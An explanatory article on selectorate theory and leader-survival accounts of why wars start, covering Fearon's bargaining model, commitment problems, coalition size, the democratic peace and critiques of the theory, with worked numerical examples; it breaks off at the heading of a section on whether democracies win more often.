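# Selectorate theory and leaders' survival in office as explanations of why wars start

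## Why would a leader's interest in keeping office matter for war?

Selectorate theory and other theories of leader survival explain war as a choice that particular people make while trying to stay in power. Much earlier work on international relations treated a state such as France or Japan as if it had one mind and one interest. Selectorate theory starts from the number of supporters a leader needs. A rival account starts from what happens to leaders after they lose office, which can be a comfortable retirement, prison or death. Both build on the simpler bargaining model of war, in which each state acts as one person.

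### The bargaining model

Wars destroy lives and wealth, and both sides know this before they begin. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that this makes war harder to explain than most historians and political scientists had assumed. Whatever terms a war ends on, the two sides could have agreed to them at the start and avoided the losses. An explanation therefore has to identify what stopped them, not just show that a leader expected the gains from fighting to exceed the losses.

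Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, so it is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + c_B. The divisions between those limits form the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so the range exists whenever fighting has any cost.

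Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a cost of war of 0.05. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to each. Both sides would prefer any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 to war, and an even split is the obvious choice. If A had a 0.8 chance of winning, the range would be 0.75 to 0.85. A would get more, but neither side would have more reason to fight. Relative strength determines the terms of a deal, so something else must explain why the sides fail to reach one.

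The result needs a few assumptions, which Fearon thought mild. Leaders must not enjoy gambling with their country's survival (he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception). The prize must also be divisible, and some prizes seem not to be. France and Prussia, for example, went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon answered that states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even if a prize is indivisible, two states could hold a lottery for it with the same odds as the war, which would spare both the cost of fighting. The problem is that neither can be sure the loser will respect the draw.

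Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. One is private information combined with a motive to bluff. If both sides in the example felt certain of victory, each would hold out for 0.95 and no split could satisfy them. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but a state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rival discounts what it says. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it couldn't share its war plan without spoiling it, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japanese troops.

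Powell accepted this mechanism but thought it gave a strange reading of some wars. If ignorance causes war, learning about the enemy should make peace easier. But as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims between 1938 and 1939, it became less willing to accommodate him.

### Commitment problems and preventive war

The other reason for failure, a commitment problem, can arise even when nobody has secrets. A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their promises. The problem matters most when power is shifting, and it can lead to preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later.

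Suppose the two states divide a new pie of 1 in each of five periods. War still reduces each side's total by 0.05, and the winner takes all the remaining pies. One side has a 0.5 chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 0.2 chance in any later period. If it fights now, it expects 0.5 × 5 − 0.05 = 2.45.

If the declining side keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it now is the whole of the first pie, worth 1. After that, the rival is stronger. In Fearon's version of the model the rising side makes the demands, so it will leave the declining side only what war would then bring, which is 0.2 × 4 − 0.05 = 0.75. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.75 to the declining side, less than it expects from war now, so it attacks.

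If the two sides split every pie evenly, each would get 2.5, slightly more than either expects from war. The rising side would agree to this in the first period, but by the second it could get more by breaking the agreement, and the declining side can foresee this.

The ceiling depends on who makes the offers, and Powell's method gives the declining side a higher one. From the second period on, the rising side could get 0.8 × 4 − 0.05 = 3.15 by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and that leaves at most 0.85 of the four remaining pies for the declining side. The ceiling becomes 1.85, still well short of 2.45. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. Here the value of war to the rising side jumps by 0.70, while a war would waste only 0.10. A smaller decline need not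 lead to war. If the weaker side's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, peace could be worth as much as 2.55 to it even in Fearon's version, and a deal could hold.

On this account, a declining state may attack even if it doesn't fear invasion, because it wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon didn't think fear of decline caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superhuman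 AI. The same worry arises over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks.

In principle, a rising state can avoid this problem by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon saw the old European custom of "compensation" as an example. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

### From states to leaders

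So far each state has been treated as a single person who receives all its gains and bears the whole burden of war. In reality, soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the burden, and a leader who wins a province may be out of office before it brings in any revenue. Fearon set this problem aside in a footnote, though he said he believed such domestic mechanisms were very important in practice.

Powell's small model of this has a government that faces a rival state abroad and an opposition at home. Whichever faction holds power keeps most of what the country has, but must give the other faction enough to stop it from rebelling. Suppose the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. As before, the country has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting destroys a tenth of the pie, so war is worth 0.45 to each country as a whole. The government has a 0.5 chance of staying in power if there is no war, and a 0.9 chance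 if it fights and wins. If it loses, both factions get nothing.

In peace, the government expects half of whatever the country obtains, because it is equally likely to get the large share or the small one. After a victory, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the country's winnings. War is therefore worth 0.45 × 0.74, or about 0.33, to the government. A peace deal would have to give the country about 0.67 of the pie to match that, but the rival state will concede no more than 0.55. The two countries go to war because one government wants to keep office, though they would have settled if each had been a single person. The opposition could prevent the war by promising the government a generous share after a change of power, but nothing would make it keep that promise either.

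Two quantities do the work in this example, and in one form or another every later model of leaders and war uses them:

- how the outcome of a dispute changes the leader's chance of keeping office, which here rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with a victory;
- how bad it is to lose office, which here means living on 0.2 of the country's wealth instead of 0.8.

A leader's private stakes are the difference between life in office and life out of it, including any punishment that follows removal. Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders will concede more to get a peaceful settlement the less an international outcome affects their tenure and the milder the consequences of losing office.

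Neither quantity has much effect without the other. If victory left the government's chance of survival at 0.5, it would accept any deal worth 0.45 to the country, as a unitary state would. The same would be true if the two factions always shared the wealth equally, because the government would lose nothing by leaving office. So a leader who is certain to lose office after a defeat may still be cautious or bold for ordinary national reasons, if they can expect a comfortable retirement.

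The desire to keep office can also favour peace. Suppose that even a successful war would exhaust the government's supporters and cut its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.3. The government would then accept a deal worth as little as 0.34 to the country, which is less than the country could expect from fighting. Now suppose instead that a government has only a 0.1 chance of surviving in peace, and that victory would raise this to 0.5. It would want about 0.87 of the pie before giving up the war. Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when a leader takes a risky action, such as war, because they expect to lose office otherwise.

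Theories of leader survival differ mainly in how they explain these quantities. Selectorate theory derives them from the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in office. Debs and Goemans put more weight on what happens to leaders after they lose office.

### Democracies, autocracies and the democratic peace

Most tests of these ideas compare democracies with autocracies. A democracy here is, roughly, a country where voters can remove the government in free and competitive elections. In an autocracy they can't, whether the ruler is a king, a general or a party chairman. Researchers usually score countries on a scale and then choose a cutoff, so different datasets can classify the same borderline country differently.

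The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden, a widely used source, sorts countries into four types. According to the Pew Research Center, V-Dem's latest report lists 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies (which hold elections that are not free and fair) and 35 closed autocracies. In the same report, V-Dem moved the United States from the liberal to the electoral group of democracies, citing weaker checks on the president. As Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) points out, V-Dem still regards American elections as free and fair, so it still classes the country as a democracy.

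The best-known finding about the two kinds of regime is that democracies very rarely fight wars against each other, a pattern called the democratic peace. According to Democracy Action Lab's research review *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), the statistical work began with Dean Babst. In 1964 he examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Critics cite the War of 1812 and the Spanish-American War as counterexamples. The political scientist John Owen replied that the countries involved either didn't see each other as liberal democracies or weren't really liberal. His defence works only if researchers decide what counts as liberal before looking at which countries fought each other.

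A more serious doubt is whether democracy causes the peace. Rich trading countries tend to be democratic, and Erik Gartzke has argued that open markets and shared economic interests keep them from fighting. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to explain the finding away. No rival explanation in the literature comes close. That is good evidence that the pattern isn't an accident of wealth or trade, but it doesn't show which part of democracy matters. Shared norms of compromise might be enough, or voters' punishment of leaders who bluff and back down. Debs and Goemans emphasize that democratic leaders' tenure depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and that these leaders do relatively well after leaving office.

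The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of countries, which researchers call dyads. Individually, democracies look much less peaceful. A 1989 study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, as summarised by Democracy Action Lab, found them no less likely than other regimes to start or join disputes, though less likely to escalate them to war. Democracies do start conflicts with autocracies, which a theory that elected leaders are simply more peaceful would fail to explain.

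It also matters whether a study counts war initiation (being the side that starts a war) or war involvement (being in one at all). In 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland after the Finns refused to give up some small islands near Leningrad. Finland didn't initiate the war, but its government's choice was part of the cause. Fearon recounts that it refused largely because it didn't trust Stalin to stop at the islands. Initiation is closer to what people mean by a leader choosing war, but the side that attacks first may not be the side whose demands made a settlement impossible. Debs and Goemans tested their theory on involvement, so their results aren't direct evidence about who attacks.

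### Measuring how leaders survive

To test these ideas, researchers need to know who ruled each country, for how long, and how their rule ended. The standard source is Archigos, a dataset that covered 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 when Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza (2009) described it in *Introducing Archigos*. The current version runs to the end of 2015.

The Archigos dataset lists the person who actually held power, usually the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state. It counts Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic even from 1938 to 1942, when someone else was formally president. For each leader it records whether entry and exit followed the country's rules, broke them (as in a coup), or came about through direct action by a foreign state. It codes a coup that foreigners merely encouraged,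 like the one against Mossadeq in Iran, as a domestic irregular removal. It also records the worst thing that happened to the leader within a year of leaving office: nothing, exile, prison or death. The one-year limit makes it more likely that the punishment was for conduct in office, but it leaves out slower reprisals.

A newer dataset, described in the *Codebook* by Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), goes back to 1789. Its definition of a leader, anyone at or near the top of political power, is broader than the one in Archigos. The dataset records how leaders were appointed and how they left office, but it has no separate variable for what happened to them afterwards, so studies of punishment still rely on Archigos.

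Leaders' time in office varies widely. Goemans and colleagues found a median of 729 days but a mean of 1,523, because a few rulers last for decades. Some leaders are also still in power when the data end, which leaves their total time in office unknown. Averages handle both problems badly, so most researchers use hazard models instead.

The hazard of losing office is the rate at which leaders still in power lose office at a given moment. If 100 leaders take office on the same day, 20 fall in the first year, and 8 of the remaining 80 fall in the second, the yearly hazard drops from 20% to 10%. A leader who is still in power when the data end counts as a survivor for every year up to that point and then leaves the calculation, so the researcher doesn't have to guess when that leader lost office.

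A common form of the model is h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx). Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard after t years in office, x might be 1 for leaders who have lost a war and 0 for everyone else, and researchers estimate β from the data. If exp(β) is 2, defeated leaders lose office at twice the rate of otherwise similar leaders who have served equally long. This simple version assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout a leader's time in power, which is often doubtful because a defeat may be most dangerous in the first few months. Researchers can also estimate separate hazards for losing office through elections and through coups, which matters when a war lowers one risk and raises the other.

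A hazard model alone can't separate the effect of war on a leader's survival from the leader's choice of which wars to start. Leaders tend to start the wars they expect to survive, so a low rate of removal among them is weak evidence of what would happen to a leader who was pushed into a war. The influence may also run the other way, when a leader starts a crisis because he or she is already likely to lose office. In 2003, Chiozza and Goemans tried to deal with this by jointly estimating how the risk of losing office changes the chance of starting a crisis and how a crisis changes the risk of losing office.

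## How does the number of supporters a leader needs affect the choice to fight?

In Powell's model of a government with a rival at home, victory in war improves the government's chance of staying in power, but the model doesn't explain why. Selectorate theory offers an explanation based on how many supporters a leader needs. A leader who depends on many people can't pay each of them much, so he or she has to keep their support through successful policies, and losing a war is a policy failure. A leader who depends on only a few can keep them with money and jobs, even if the war is lost.

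Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, built a model of war on this idea, and the same four political scientists expanded it into a general theory of government in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The course notes *Chapter 6 Selectorate theory (Week 8)* quote them as aiming to "bring closure to the debate on the causal mechanism" of the democratic peace. They complained that earlier writers on institutions had mostly asserted that elected leaders are constrained, without deriving it, and that writers who credited shared democratic norms couldn't explain why democracies had conquered colonies or run covert operations against each other.

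### The selectorate and the winning coalition

The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and its size is S. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, and its size is W. In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while W depends on the voting rules. A prime minister in a two-party parliament needs just over half the seats, and each member needs just over half the votes in one constituency, so about a quarter of the voters can be enough. In an autocracy the coalition is often a small group of powerful people. The selectorate is then everyone whose military rank or party membership gives them some chance of installing or removing a leader.

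Using separate numbers for the size of the winning coalition (W) and the size of the selectorate (S) makes it possible to distinguish regimes that would look alike on a single scale from autocracy to democracy. A junta has a small W and a small S. A one-party state that holds rigged elections may have an equally small W but a very large S, and the theory implies that its ruler is safer than the leader of a junta.

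Leaders keep supporters with a mixture of private goods, which only the supporters receive, and public goods, which everyone in the country shares. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give a simple example of how the number of supporters a leader needs (W) affects this mixture in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. A leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If the leader needs 10 supporters, dividing the money gives them $100 each, so they prefer the money. If the leader needs 100, they would get only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them.

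Most real policies combine public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates's work on African governments that forced farmers to sell their crops to a state board, usually below the world price. A higher price would have helped all farmers, but the governments preferred to keep it low and hand out cheap loans, fertiliser and seed, because they could choose which farmers got them.

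### Why a small coalition stays loyal

To replace a leader, a challenger has to attract at least W supporters, the number needed to hold power, and leave the leader with fewer than W. That usually means winning over people who are already doing well. The challenger can promise them a lot, but they can't be sure of receiving it for long.

In the 2002 model, members of the selectorate like some politicians more than others, for reasons such as friendship or shared ideology. Everyone knows how much each member likes the current leader, but nobody learns how much each likes the challenger until the challenger takes power. The new leader then rebuilds the coalition around the members who like him or her most, because they are the hardest for the next challenger to win over, and may drop people who helped with the takeover. Before the takeover, each member's chance of a lasting place in the new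 coalition is therefore W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

Suppose a country has resources R = 100 to divide and a selectorate of S = 100. With a coalition of 5, each supporter receives 20. A supporter who defects has a 5 in 100 chance of getting 20 again under the new leader, which is worth 1 on average, so loyalty is better by 19. With a coalition of 50, each supporter receives 2. A defector has an even chance of getting 2 again, which is also worth 1, so loyalty is better by only 1. In general, loyalty is better by R/W − R/S, where W is the size of the coalition.

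The theory's predictions about war depend on the margin between what supporters get from the leader and what they would expect from a challenger. A defeat that reduces each supporter's benefits by 3 outweighs a margin of 1 but leaves most of a margin of 19. Saddam Hussein's army suffered a crushing defeat in Kuwait in 1991, yet his core supporters stayed with him and put down the uprisings that followed.

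A leader is also less secure when the selectorate is smaller and the coalition stays the same size. If the coalition of 5 came from a selectorate of only 10, a defector would have an even chance of a place in the next coalition, and the margin would fall from 19 to 10. So a general who rules through five of the ten officers with a say in who leads is less secure than a party boss who could replace any of five lieutenants from a hundred eager members.

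### The war game

The 1999 model puts two such leaders, of countries A and B, into a dispute.

1. A's leader either negotiates or attacks. A leader who attacks also chooses what share of the country's resources, g, to add to the war effort.
2. B's leader sees this and responds, either by coming to terms or by fighting back with a share of B's own resources.
3. The dispute ends in a settlement or in victory for one side. The chance of victory depends on the military balance at the start and on what each side has added to it.
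4. Each leader gives whatever he or she didn't spend on the war to the winning coalition as private goods.
5. A challenger appears in each country, and the supporters decide whether to keep their leader.

Leaders look ahead to the last step when they make the earlier choices. A leader survives if

(1 − g)R/W + q + v ≥ R/S + q′.

The left side is what a supporter has received under the current leader:

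- (1 − g)R/W is the supporter's private reward, an equal share of what remains after war spending;
- q is the leader's general performance, meaning everything else that supporters like or dislike about his or her time in office;
- v is the value to each supporter of the way the dispute ended, which is the same whether the coalition has five members or fifty.

The right side is what the challenger offers. A defector has a W/S chance of receiving a share worth R/W, so the expected value of that share is R/S. The term q′ is the general performance that supporters expect from the challenger.

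### Who tries harder to win

In this example, R and S are still 100, and q and q′ are zero. Victory is worth +3 to each supporter and defeat −3. The country will lose if its leader makes no extra effort, but will win if the leader spends half of R.

| What each supporter gets | W = 5 | W = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effort, defeat | 20 − 3 = 17 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Half of R spent, victory | 10 + 3 = 13 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
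| Challenger's offer | 1 | 1 |

When the coalition has 5 members, the effort costs each of them 10 and gains them 6, so they would rather keep the money and lose the war. The leader survives either way, but the members like the leader better after a cheap defeat than after an expensive victory. When the coalition has 50 members, the effort costs each of them only 1 for the same gain of 6. Without the effort, the leader falls, because keeping the leader is worth −1 to each member and the challenger is worth 1.

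Victory is worth the same to a supporter in either country, but each supporter in the small coalition gives up more for it, because the money spent on the war would otherwise have been split 5 ways rather than 50. With these numbers, supporters gain from the leader trying hard if the coalition has at least 9 members, and a leader who loses without trying hard falls if it has more than 25. A leader with 15 supporters would survive a defeat, but still has a reason to try hard if the next challenger might be unusually attractive to those supporters.

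Bueno de Mesquita writes in a review essay, *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, that autocrats are in more danger from officers and bureaucrats they have failed to pay than from a foreign army. They would therefore usually do better to spend money at home than on winning a war.

### Who picks easier targets

The second result concerns whether to fight at all. Suppose a negotiated settlement is worth 0 to each supporter. A leader with 50 supporters who settles gives them 2 each, which beats the challenger's 1, so the leader stays in office. If the leader instead fights with half of the country's resources, each supporter ends up with 4 after a victory but −2 after a defeat. Because a defeat would remove the leader, the chance of keeping office after fighting equals the chance of winning the war.

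Real leaders aren't perfectly safe in peacetime, so they don't need to be certain of winning before they fight. Suppose an elected leader has a 0.9 chance of staying in office if there is peace, is sure to stay after a victory, and is sure to be removed after a defeat. That leader should fight only if the chance of winning is above 0.9. This high threshold is why, under the theory, democracies should start wars only when they are nearly sure of victory.

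A leader with 5 supporters can give them 23 after a victory or 17 after a defeat without extra effort. Both are far above 1, so the fear of losing office doesn't rule out war, whatever the odds. If this leader does what is best on average for the coalition, he or she will fight whenever the chance of winning is above one half.

But being able to survive a defeat doesn't by itself give a leader a reason to go to war. Under the bargaining model, a small coalition that expects to lose would still prefer any settlement in which each member loses less than 3. Bueno de Mesquita argues that autocrats don't try as hard as democrats to find settlements, because a failed policy does them less harm. This explains why autocrats may be careless about peace, but a full explanation of why they fight must also include something they want from the war.

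The model also contains an exception for democratic leaders. The leader with 50 supporters has a margin of only 1, so a settlement that left each supporter worse off by more than 1 would remove the leader from office just as a defeat would. Faced with such a settlement, the leader would do better to fight, even at poor odds. Bueno de Mesquita allows for this when he writes that democracies go to war either with a high chance of victory or after all efforts at negotiation have failed, as in 1938 and 1939. He also suggests that John Kennedy may have risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba because he feared impeachment if he did nothing, although he knew the missiles hardly changed the strategic balance.

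### How the two results produce a democratic peace

Suppose two countries are equally strong, and extra effort by only one side would decide a war between them. If both are autocracies, neither leader adds much effort, so the odds stay even. Neither has to worry greatly about losing, so a war between them is possible.

If a democracy fights an autocracy of the same size, the democracy will put half its resources into the war and the autocracy will put in less. The elected leader can therefore expect to win, and can risk attacking. An autocrat thinking of attacking the democracy can expect to lose for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that the extra effort makes democracies unattractive targets.

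If both states are democracies, each leader would put large amounts of resources into a war, and the two efforts would cancel out. Each side's odds of winning would return to about even, far below what either leader needs to choose to fight, so they negotiate.

The same reasoning holds when one democracy is much stronger than the other. The stronger side's leader may be confident enough to fight, but the weaker side's leader would then almost certainly lose the war and then office. Giving way is safer for the weaker leader, as long as a leader can make the concession and stay in office.

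A war between democracies would normally need both leaders to think they were nearly certain to win. If they agreed about the odds, their estimated chances of victory would add up to 100%, but if both were 90% confident, the total would be 180%. Leaders do overestimate their chances, but here the combined error would have to be large. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its own chief of staff thought the odds were even. A leader who needed near-certainty would have held back. Bueno de Mesquita goes further and cites a proof by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that mutual optimism can't lead rational leaders to war at all, unless they begin with different beliefs about each other and ignore what the other side's actions reveal. The selectorate argument doesn't need a result that strong, because requiring near-certainty already makes mutual overconfidence less likely to end in war.

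The argument assumes that all leaders want to stay in office, and it doesn't require elected leaders to be more peaceful or decent than autocrats. The theory therefore accounts for colonial wars, in which democracies attacked societies too weak to resist much. An explanation based on democratic norms needs a reason why the norms stopped applying in these wars.

Bueno de Mesquita adds that a powerful democracy may bully a weaker one into submission, and cites the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The example fits his claim imperfectly, because the Americans were blocking the return of an elected government rather than coercing one in office. The elected president, Juan Bosch, had lost power in a coup in 1963, and the Americans landed while his supporters were trying to bring him back. Still, the Dominican forces could not have mounted serious resistance, and the theory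 predicts that elected leaders will choose opponents of that kind.

Autocrats should be as careful as democratic leaders when the victor is likely to remove a defeated ruler, because loyal cronies cannot protect them from that. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this danger is greatest when the opponent is a democracy, since democracies overthrow foreign rivals more often than other victors do.

### Why punish a defeat that has already happened?

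Debs and Goemans question the step on which both results depend. Supporters decide whether to keep their leader after the war is over, so those who lost 3 have lost it whether the leader stays or goes. If they are forward-looking, they should ignore the defeat and compare only what the leader and the challenger will each give them from now on.

In the worked example, removing v from the survival condition eliminates the difference between the two kinds of leader. If the war is over and all of R is available again, a member of the coalition of 50 can expect 2 from the current leader and 1 from the challenger, so the leader who lost the war without trying now survives. There is no longer any reason to spend half the budget on victory or to be choosy about opponents.

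The most natural reply is that supporters learn about their leader from a defeat. A leader who has lost a war may be incompetent, and incompetent leaders will probably make other mistakes. Suppose that supporters now expect their leader to perform worse than the challenger in future, at a loss of d to each supporter. Members of the coalition of 50 will defect if d is more than 1, but members of the coalition of 5 will stay unless d is more than 19. If d is between 1 and 19, only the leader with the larger coalition will fall, so coalition size still matters even if every supporter looks only to the future.

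This repair changes the theory, however, because the effect of a defeat now depends on how much supporters learn from it about their leader. They may learn little from losing a long war against a stronger enemy, but they learn a lot from losing quickly to a weaker one. They might also be able to see that the war was hopeless from the start, or that the generals were to blame. The original model leaves all this out and treats the penalty for defeat as fixed.

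A different reply is that supporters punish failure as a matter of policy, because leaders take more care when they know they will lose their jobs if they are defeated. But supporters also lose something by carrying out the threat. The margin of loyalty helps the theory again here, because a member of the large coalition gives up only 1 by replacing the leader, while a member of the small coalition gives up 19. Voters therefore lose little by punishing a failed leader, but a general with a monopoly on cement imports would lose too much to do so, and the leader knows this. Even a loss of 1 is a reason not to follow through, so this reply works best alongside the first one, where a little doubt about the leader's competence is enough to outweigh a loss that small.

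### Is victory a public good?

Debs and Goemans also doubt that victory is a public good. In the survival condition, v is the same for every supporter, however many there are. That assumption is reasonable for a war that removes a threat of invasion, but less so for a war that captures an oilfield, because the leader can choose who gets the oil revenue.

In *The Selectorate Theory and International Politics*, Siverson and Bueno de Mesquita accept that some prizes can be divided. They therefore predict that states with small coalitions should be more likely to enter disputes over land or resources, which leaders can hand out to their supporters. Leaders with large coalitions should care less about such prizes because each supporter's share would be tiny. These rewards give autocrats the motive for war that was missing from the account of them.

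But spoils also undermine the result about effort. Suppose that victory brings spoils worth 60 for the coalition to divide, on top of the shared benefit. With 5 supporters, each gets another 12, so the war effort now gains each of them 18 and costs them 10, and they want their leader to try hard. Any spoils above 20, a fifth of the country's resources, are enough to change their minds. Supporters in the coalition of 50 still want their leader to try hard, but the two coalitions no longer differ in this. The claim that democracies fight harder should therefore hold for wars over security or policy, but may fail for wars of plunder. A test that combines both kinds of war could miss the effect even if it is real.

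Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, argues that differences in what conquest is worth to rulers might explain the democratic peace, without assuming that leaders are punished for defeat. The value of conquered territory depends on the taxes its new rulers will impose. A dictator can tax the new subjects and keep the money. If a democracy gives the conquered people the same rights as its own citizens, they vote on taxes and share in the spending, so the original citizens gain little. Two democracies then have little economic reason to take each other over.

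Fearon's argument depends on the commitment to equal rights. Colonial powers made no such commitment to most of the people they ruled, so they could profit from conquest much as a dictator does. Colonial wars are therefore consistent with both theories and don't help us choose between them. A better test case would be a democracy that could easily conquer a weak democratic neighbour. In selectorate theory, the leader's only reason to hold back is that the neighbour will probably concede first. In Fearon's model, conquering the neighbour would bring little gain.

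Krainin and Ramsay (2018), in *Dyadic Conflict*, model two states bargaining over something that is partly a public good and partly a source of private income. They argue that different regimes can behave differently in similar circumstances only if they have different preferences over settlements. In their model, the potential for conflict depends on the combination of the two states' regimes. They also cite evidence that states are prone to conflict while they are becoming democratic. This fits poorly with a theory that treats W, the size of the winning coalition, as a smooth scale, because a dictator who starts to share power with a few hundred more people might at first become more likely to fight.

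### Does the peace follow from the premises?

The objections so far concern particular assumptions, but Arena and Nicoletti (2014) make a broader one in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*. They build simple models that keep the core of the theory, in which leaders want to stay in office and depend on coalitions of different sizes, but drop several modelling choices they consider peculiar. These models don't unambiguously predict the democratic peace. In them, leaders with large coalitions may also rely on club goods rather than public goods. A whole group can share club goods but outsiders cannot, as with a pension scheme open only to the occupations that vote for the governing party.

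This result could depend on where the money for war comes from. In the war model, the money for extra effort comes out of private goods, so each member of a large coalition loses little. But in the theory's own account of domestic politics, leaders with large coalitions spend mainly on public goods. If war takes money from schools, every supporter loses the full value of the schools, and that loss doesn't shrink as the coalition grows. The same is true of club goods.

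In the $1,000 example, each dollar spent on public goods is worth two cents to every citizen, so a war effort of $50 deprives each of them of public goods worth $1. In a coalition of 500, each member's share of that $50 as private goods would be only 10 cents, but the member actually loses the $1 they would have had in schools and roads. Once the coalition passes 50 members, making it larger no longer reduces each member's loss. That loss is still much smaller in a democracy, at $1, than in a dictatorship with 5 supporters, at $10. But this removes the implication that a democracy with a very large coalition will try harder than one with a moderately large coalition.

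The prediction of peace is more fragile, because it assumes that both leaders are reasonably safe to begin with. In the example of two equally sized democracies with 50 supporters each, one leader might have presided over a bad recession, so that q is −2.5. In peace, this leader's supporters get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they defect to the challenger, who offers 1. To stay in office, the leader needs a diplomatic success worth at least 1.5 to each supporter, but the other leader can give away no more than 1 per supporter without losing office. If one country gains only what the other loses, no settlement keeps both leaders in office. Victory in a war would give the first leader's supporters 1 − 2.5 + 3 = 1.5, which is just enough to keep them loyal, so the leader has nothing to lose by attacking at any odds. The second leader fights back because the necessary concession would also mean losing office.

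This is gambling for resurrection, and in the model it is mostly a problem for democracies. A dictator with 5 supporters in the same recession still gives them 17.5 each and does not need a war. An elected leader's thin margin encourages caution when the leader is popular and recklessness when the leader is unpopular. The 1999 article discusses democratic leaders' incentive to use war as a diversion, but a theory with this implication can't rule out war between democracies.

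Defenders can reply that the theory only has to show why the conditions for such wars seldom occur together. These wars require a desperate leader, a foreign leader who can't make the concession that would save the first one, and a coalition in which nobody sees through the desperate leader's attempt. The last condition is hard to meet where the opposition has strong reason to expose the attempt. Siverson and Bueno de Mesquita also argue that some critics have drawn mistaken inferences from the theory, but they concede that researchers need better measures of its main variables.

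Arena and Nicoletti want to revise selectorate theory rather than abandon it, and they keep its emphasis on the size of the winning coalition. A more modest version of the theory would claim that leaders with large coalitions have more to fear from defeat and that paying for victory costs them less per supporter. Either claim could be true without the other. If voters punish defeat but war spending comes mainly from cuts to schools and pensions, elected leaders should choose their opponents carefully but not fight especially hard.

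## Do democracies fight harder and pick weaker opponents?

Selectorate theory implies that leaders with large winning coalitions should start wars only when they are nearly sure to win, and should spend heavily on a war that proves difficult. The theory's four authors designed their model to explain two patterns that political scientists already knew about: the democratic peace, and the fact that democracies usually win the wars they do fight. The model's success in explaining those patterns is therefore weak evidence that it is right. In 2004 they tested it harder by deriving five new predictions and checking them against data on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993.

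### Five new predictions

Some of the predictions concerned lesser disputes, in which states threaten each other or use a little force without going to war. Backing down over a fishing ground hurts a leader's supporters less than losing a war, so a leader with a large coalition should want good odds before entering a dispute and even better odds before entering a war. The authors found that leaders with large coalitions were less willing than others to fight wars unless the odds were overwhelming, and that they were also selective about disputes, though less so. Leaders with small coalitions showed no such selectivity. The results held when the authors compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effects of lasting national differences such as geography.

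Small-coalition leaders seem more indifferent to their chances of winning than the theory predicts. In the model, even the leader with 5 supporters gained from fighting only when the chance of winning was above one half, so autocrats should give the odds some consideration. Perhaps they do, and the researchers' estimates of the odds were too rough to detect a weak effect. Or some autocrats may fight for reasons that have little to do with winning.

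The theory's remaining predictions concern how much effort leaders put into a war. Sun Tzu, writing for a king, advised against raising a second levy of troops for the same war. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, argued in 1984 that the United States should fight only with the clear intention of winning, and should then commit enough forces to do it. By the theory's logic, both gave their leaders good advice, because a king who keeps adding troops is spending money that his cronies expect to receive. Democracies did try harder than autocracies when a war failed to end quickly, and they demobilised much more slowly afterwards. An autocrat would rather have the money back, but an elected leader who fought to change another country's policy may need an army to enforce the change.

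These results fit the theory well. But the article uses "democracy" and "large coalition" interchangeably, and elected leaders differ from autocrats in many ways besides coalition size. For example, they face a free press and an organised opposition, and either could make them more careful.

### Do democracies win more often?

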